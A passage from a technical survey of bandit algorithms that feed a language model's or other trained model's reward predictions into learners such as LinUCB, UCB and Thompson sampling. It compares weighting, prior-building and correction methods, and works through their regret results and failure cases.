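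Forgone outcomes are more reliable against an opponent that changes its behaviour gradually. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, consider two players who both use algorithms such as Hedge or Exp3. A few different choices by one player barely change the other's probabilities, so a player with low standard regret also has low policy regret. Their version of policy regret compares what happened with what would have happened if the player had switched to a fixed option for the last m rounds, and the guarantee holds only if m is much smaller than √T. It doesn't cover the rival that copies last week's price, because one price change completely changes what that rival does next.

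## Filling in missing rewards with a trained model's predictions

A trained model can predict the reward an unchosen option would have given, even when no relation between the options is known. The learner can treat each prediction as data, as if it had observed part of a reward, or it can use real rewards to correct the predictions. Treating predictions as data helps most in the first rounds, but it also carries any systematic error in the model directly into the value estimates.

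### Predictions entered as data

Pershin and colleagues add a language model's predictions to LinUCB. Their learner fits a separate regression for each option, so without the predictions a reward from one option would tell it nothing about the others. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Before the reward arrives, the language model predicts it.
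3. The learner sees the real reward and adds it to that option's regression with weight 1.
4. The language model predicts the rewards of all the other options.
5. The learner updates E, a moving average of the squared errors of the predictions from step 2, and uses it to set a weight w.
6. It adds each prediction r̂ to the regression of its option with weight w, so that V ← V + w·x·xᵀ and b ← b + w·r̂·x.

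The entries in step 6 are pseudo-observations. At w = 0.1, ten of them count as much as one real reward. The rule for the weight, called calibration gating, is

w = w₀ · exp(−ηE),

where w₀ is the highest possible weight and η sets how strongly errors reduce it. With w₀ = 0.3 and η = 10, an average squared error of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.18, and an error of 0.25 gives 0.025.

Pershin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on two tasks of 100 rounds each. In the first, the learner recommends one of five news articles and gets a reward of 1 if it is the one the reader clicked. In the second, it decides whether to eat a mushroom. With the generic prompt, they asked GPT-4o mini what reward the other options would have produced. With the task-specific prompt, they asked how likely the reader was to click on each article.

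| Task | Setup | Regret after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| News | No language model | 32 |
| News | Generic prompt, weight fixed at 0.1 | 35 |
| News | Task-specific prompt, weight fixed at 0.1 | 26 |
| News | Task-specific prompt, calibration gating | 33 |
| Mushrooms | No language model | 265 |
| Mushrooms | Generic prompt, weight fixed at 0.1 | 295 |
| Mushrooms | Generic prompt plus descriptions of the mushrooms | 365 |

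The best result came from a fixed weight, and the gated version did no better than having no model at all. Every figure comes from a single run, and the differences are small enough to be luck. Only about 38 of 100 news rounds contained an article the reader clicked, so a learner that picked at random would have had a regret of about 30. The learner without a model did no better than that, and the best learner got about six more clicks than the one without a model. In the mushroom task, eating one poisonous mushroom adds 40 to regret, which is more than the gap between 265 and 295.

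The prompt probably matters. With the generic prompt, the model made vague click predictions between 0.2 and 0.5, and on the mushroom task its predicted reward for the same option flipped between −35 and +5 from round to round. Nobody tried a task-specific prompt on that task.

### What the error check misses

Pershin and colleagues say gating failed because its weight fell below 0.02 by the end of the run. But they also report that the error E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a weight between 0.13 and 0.18, higher than the fixed weight that worked. A weight of 0.02 would need an error of about 0.27. Either the reported weight or the reported error must be wrong, so it is unclear why gating failed.

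A more basic problem with the error measure is that when a reward is 0 or 1, even a perfect prediction of its probability has a squared error, because the outcome is random. For a headline with a click rate of 50%, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 0.25, and gating with η = 10 leaves it only 8% of its weight. For a headline with a click rate of 5%, a useless model that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.05 and keeps 61% of its weight. On the news task, a model that always predicted no click would have had an error similar to the one Pershin and colleagues report.

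The check also covers only options the learner picks. Suppose the model predicts headline A's click rate correctly but puts headline B's 0.2 too low. If the site mostly shows A, the error average reflects mostly the accurate predictions for A, and the learner keeps adding the low predictions to B's record at full weight.

### When predictions outweigh real rewards

With n = 20 real rewards and m = 1,000 predictions of weight w = 0.1 that are off by b = 0.2 on average, the bias formula from the first section, m·w·b/(n + m·w), gives a bias of 20/120, or about 0.167. The learner counts 120 observations, but only 20 of them are real.

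Suppose the site has shown A to 1,000 visitors and B to 20, and their average click rates so far equal the true rates of 0.5 and 0.6. With no features, the bonus Pershin and colleagues use is about 1/√N for a record that counts as N observations.

| Record | Estimate | N | Bonus | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| B, real rewards only | 0.60 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
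| B, with the predictions | 0.43 | 120 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The predictions make the site show A next instead of B. Each visitor who sees A adds another prediction of 0.4 to B's record. B's estimate moves closer to 0.4 and its bonus keeps shrinking, so the site never shows B again and loses 0.1 clicks per visitor.

Reducing the predictions' weight over time limits this. If the weight starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially with a time constant of 100 rounds, all the predictions for B together count as about 10 observations. B's estimate is then 0.53 and its upper confidence bound is 0.72, so the site starts choosing B again.

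Another way to limit the damage is to fix the total weight of the predictions in advance. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) treats a language model's predicted click rate for each headline as if it came from a set number of imaginary visitors, a number tuned on past data. The learner computes one upper confidence bound from real clicks and another from real and imaginary clicks together, then uses the smaller.

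Taking the smaller bound protects the learner from predictions that are too high, because real clicks soon pull the first bound down, but it doesn't help an option whose prediction is too low. Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.5 for A and wrongly predicts 0.4 for B, and the learner uses the UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln t / n). If each prediction counts as 100 visitors, the site first tries B after about 120 real visitors. If it counts as 1,000, this takes about 12,500 visitors, and if it counts as 10,000, the site will in practice never try B.

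Ye and colleagues tested their method on records from Upworthy, a news publisher that ran 17,681 headline tests between 2013 and 2015. The tests had an average of 4.4 headlines each. GPT-4 picked the most-clicked headline in only about 38% of tests, and a version of Llama 3 trained on the publisher's data picked it in 47%. The predictions were still useful as a starting point. When each test had few visitors, the combined method did 6% to 7% better than UCB alone. With more visitors, this advantage fell to 2% to 3%, and the combined method did 4% to 5% better than the language model alone.

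Without a limit on the error, such methods aren't guaranteed to bring an improvement. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) study learners that start with old data whose means may differ from the true ones. They prove that no policy can do better than UCB run without the old data unless the learner has a useful upper bound on the difference. Their algorithm does better when given such a bound, and ignores the old data when they seem uninformative.

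### Synthetic data before the first round

Some learners get all their predictions before any real rewards arrive. *LLM-PriorCB*, for instance, uses a language model's reward estimates to build a prior for each option. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how wrong such early predictions can be before they do harm.

Bayley and colleagues used a 2020 survey in which 1,970 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. A LinUCB learner had to predict each choice. It first trained on choices that GPT-4o had made in place of survey respondents. Bayley and colleagues deliberately reversed some of these training choices. The table compares the learner's regret with that of a learner that started with no data.

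| Share of synthetic choices reversed | Regret with 1,000 synthetic choices | Regret with 10,000 synthetic choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% lower | 11.5% lower |
| 30% | 4.2% lower | 7.5% lower |
| 40% | 2.2% lower | 3.0% lower |
| 50% | 3.9% higher | 7.8% higher |
| 70% | 7.9% higher | 32.4% higher |

When half the choices are reversed, the synthetic data contain no information about what people prefer. The learner still counts them as 10,000 observations, so it assigns high confidence to the conclusion that no feature of a vaccine matters. It then needs many real choices to change its estimates.

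Replacing choices with random ones seemed much less harmful, and never clearly made the learner worse than one that started from nothing. But a random choice between two vaccines matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the choices, the most that Bayley and colleagues tried, reverses only about 35% of them. The synthetic data still help when that many choices are reversed.

The language model's own mistakes can also cancel the benefit. In a survey about travel destinations, a learner that started with choices from the model Qwen 3 had between 1.4% and 2.5% more regret than one that started with nothing, even though nobody had reversed any of the choices. The margins of error were almost as large as these increases.

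Bayley and colleagues also measured the distance between the regression weights fitted to the synthetic choices and those fitted to the real ones. In each of three surveys, ranking four language models by this distance gave the same order as ranking them by how much they helped. But computing the distance requires the real choices, which a new learner doesn't have.

### A model's variability as a measure of uncertainty

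Language models can also replace the regression. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, use one to predict rewards inside a standard bandit algorithm. Their version of Thompson sampling explores through the randomness of the model's answers, which they reduce as the run goes on. Another version removes the randomness and uses a separate rule to explore. When the options' descriptions gave the model no useful information, using it to predict rewards did considerably better than letting it pick options directly.

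*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar algorithm that collects several predictions per option and scores the option by their average plus their standard deviation. The standard deviation replaces the usual bonus, but it measures how consistent the model's predictions are, and consistent predictions can be wrong. If the model predicts 0.4 for headline B every time, B gets no bonus, even if no visitor has ever seen it. A separate exploration rule, like the one in Sun and colleagues' second version, doesn't have this weakness.

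### Correcting the predictions with real rewards

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents MLA-UCB, an algorithm first released in 2025 that uses predictions without counting them as rewards. The algorithm avoids the limit that Cheung and Lyu proved because it requires a prediction for every visitor who sees an option, as well as for a pool of other visitors. The learner can then compare predictions and rewards for the same people.

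For each option, the learner has three averages. The first, r̄, is the average reward from the n visitors who saw the option, q̄ is the average prediction for those same visitors, and q̄ₒ is the average prediction for N visitors in the pool. The value estimate is

r̄ − λ(q̄ − q̄ₒ),

where λ determines how strongly the predictions count.

Suppose 20 visitors see headline B and nine click, so r̄ is 0.45. The model's average prediction is 0.30 for these 20 visitors and 0.40 for the pool, so they seem less interested in this kind of headline than the average visitor. With λ = 1, the learner corrects for this chance difference by adding 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, which raises its estimate to 0.55.

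The model's predictions are too low for everyone, since B's true click rate is 0.6, but this doesn't affect the difference between the two averages. If every prediction were 0.2 higher, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.60, still 0.10 apart. A constant error of any size cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

The best λ follows from the variance of the estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards, τ that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two across visitors. If the pool is very large, q̄ₒ is practically a constant, and the variance is

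(σ² − 2λρστ + λ²τ²) / n.

This is smallest at λ = ρσ/τ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. Without predictions it would be σ²/n, so the predictions remove a share ρ² of the variance. With a pool of limited size, the best λ is slightly smaller and the variance becomes

σ² · [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)].

The learner estimates λ from the slope of a regression of rewards on predictions. If the predictions are useless, the slope is close to zero and the value estimate is close to the plain average. If they are consistently backwards, the slope is negative and they are as useful as if they had been right. The table shows the effect for headline B with 20 real visitors and a pool of 1,000, ignoring the error in estimating λ.

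| ρ² | Typical error of the estimate | Number of real visitors that would give the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 20 |
| 0.07 | 0.106 | 21.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.101 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 170 |

When the learner treated 1,000 predictions as observed rewards, its estimate was off by 0.167. Here the same number of predictions can only improve the estimate, apart from a small error from estimating λ.

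MLA-UCB picks each option four times, then always picks the option with the highest corrected estimate plus a bonus based on the reduced variance. For Gaussian rewards and small gaps, its long-run regret is about 1 − ρ² times that of the best algorithm without predictions. Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem can improve on this.

In one simulation with five options, the best option had the lowest average prediction, so a learner that relied on the predictions would have ranked it last. MLA-UCB still had lower regret than ordinary UCB whenever ρ² was above 0.1 and the pool had at least 500 predictions per option.

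Ji and colleagues also tested the method on two real datasets. In the first, the learner had to find which of three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) was best at answering exam questions. Its prediction was whether Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can run, got the same question right. This reflects how hard the question is, so the learner can adjust when a model happens to get easier or harder questions. It can't show which model is best, because the prediction is the same for all three. The average ρ² was 0.146, and regret fell roughly in proportion.

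In the second, the options were 20 videos from the app Kuaishou and the reward was the share of the video that a user watched. A model trained on other videos predicted this share from features of the user and the video. The average ρ² was only 0.073, and regret again fell by a similar proportion. Both gains are modest, equivalent to having about 17% and 8% more observations, respectively.

### What the correction needs

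The pool must come from the same population as the visitors who see the options. Suppose the pool contains weekday readers, with an average prediction of 0.40, but the test runs on weekends, when the average prediction is 0.30. The learner treats this difference as chance variation in which visitors it drew and, with λ = 1, overestimates the option by 0.10 however long the test runs. A constant error in the predictions doesn't cause this bias, because it cancels out.

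The visitors who see an option must also be a fair sample. In the basic bandit problem they are, because the learner picks an option without knowing anything about the next visitor. MLA-UCB therefore works with a deterministic rule, whereas the doubly robust estimate needs random choices with known probabilities. If the site personalised its headlines, it would show B to the visitors it expected to like B, and comparing them with the pool would be misleading. Ji and colleagues leave that case open. *Learning with Incomplete Context* (Yan, Zhang and Guo, 2026) does use a trained model in a personalised setting, but to fill in missing features of the visitor, not missing rewards.

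MLA-UCB also loses the benefit that the pseudo-observations were meant to provide, which is skipping options that the model correctly predicts will be bad. It needs real rewards from an option before the predictions are useful.

### Predictions for options that nobody has tried

Chen and Tong (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions*, recover some of that benefit by assuming that the model's predictions and the true means are correlated across options. This extends the update for the two fishing spots, with the predicted mean in place of the neighbouring spot. If the correlation is again 0.8 and the learner knows that the predicted mean is exactly 1, its estimate for the untried option is 0.8. The variance falls only to 0.36, as before, so the learner still has a reason to try the option.

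A learner that counts the predictions as real rewards has no such guarantee. Chen and Tong compared this learner with the corrected one on a simulated problem with a continuous range of options, where the predictions were good overall but had the wrong sign in the region around the best option. The learner that pooled predictions with rewards did well at first, then stayed near the options with high predicted rewards and had not found the best one after 200 rounds. The corrected learner detected the mismatch between rewards and predictions in that region and moved its choices to the best option.

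Another test used results from a large field study of 54 programmes that encouraged people to go to the gym. The values treated as true came from a smooth surface fitted to the 54 results, so the test was still partly a simulation. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted the number of visits for each programme, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true values. The corrected learner had much lower regret than one without predictions. The most useful predictions came from a prompt that gave the model only the minimum, maximum and average number of visits. Prompts with 4 or 12 real examples did less well.

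### Running both kinds of learner

When the accuracy of the predictions is unknown, a master algorithm can choose between a learner that uses them and one that doesn't. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* for a service that sends each query to one of K language models to get good answers at a low cost. After each choice, a trained model predicts the rewards of m related models that the learner didn't pick.

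Their first algorithm, CABS-C, subtracts an estimated bias from each prediction, divides by the probability of seeing it and pools the result with the real rewards. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order

√(dKT/(m + 1)) + ε·√(TK²/(m + 1)),

where d is the number of features of a query and ε bounds the random error in the predictions. For 10 models, 100 features, 10,000 queries, m = 4 and ε = 0.3, this is about 1,550, compared with 3,160 for a learner that uses only real rewards.

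The method may work less well in practice than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that each option's bias is the same for every query. A model that overestimates rewards on hard queries and underestimates them on easy ones breaks this assumption. CABS-C also measures the bias against its own current reward estimate, so the correction for a rarely picked option is only as accurate as that estimate. The proof requires the learner to pick every option with at least some minimum probability.

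Sridhar and colleagues' second algorithm, CABS-D, runs CABS-C alongside a learner that uses only real rewards, and shifts towards whichever has done better. They prove that its regret is of the same order as the lower of the two learners' regrets. In the example, if the predictions were misleading, its regret would be on the order of 3,160, plus the regret added while finding out which learner to follow.
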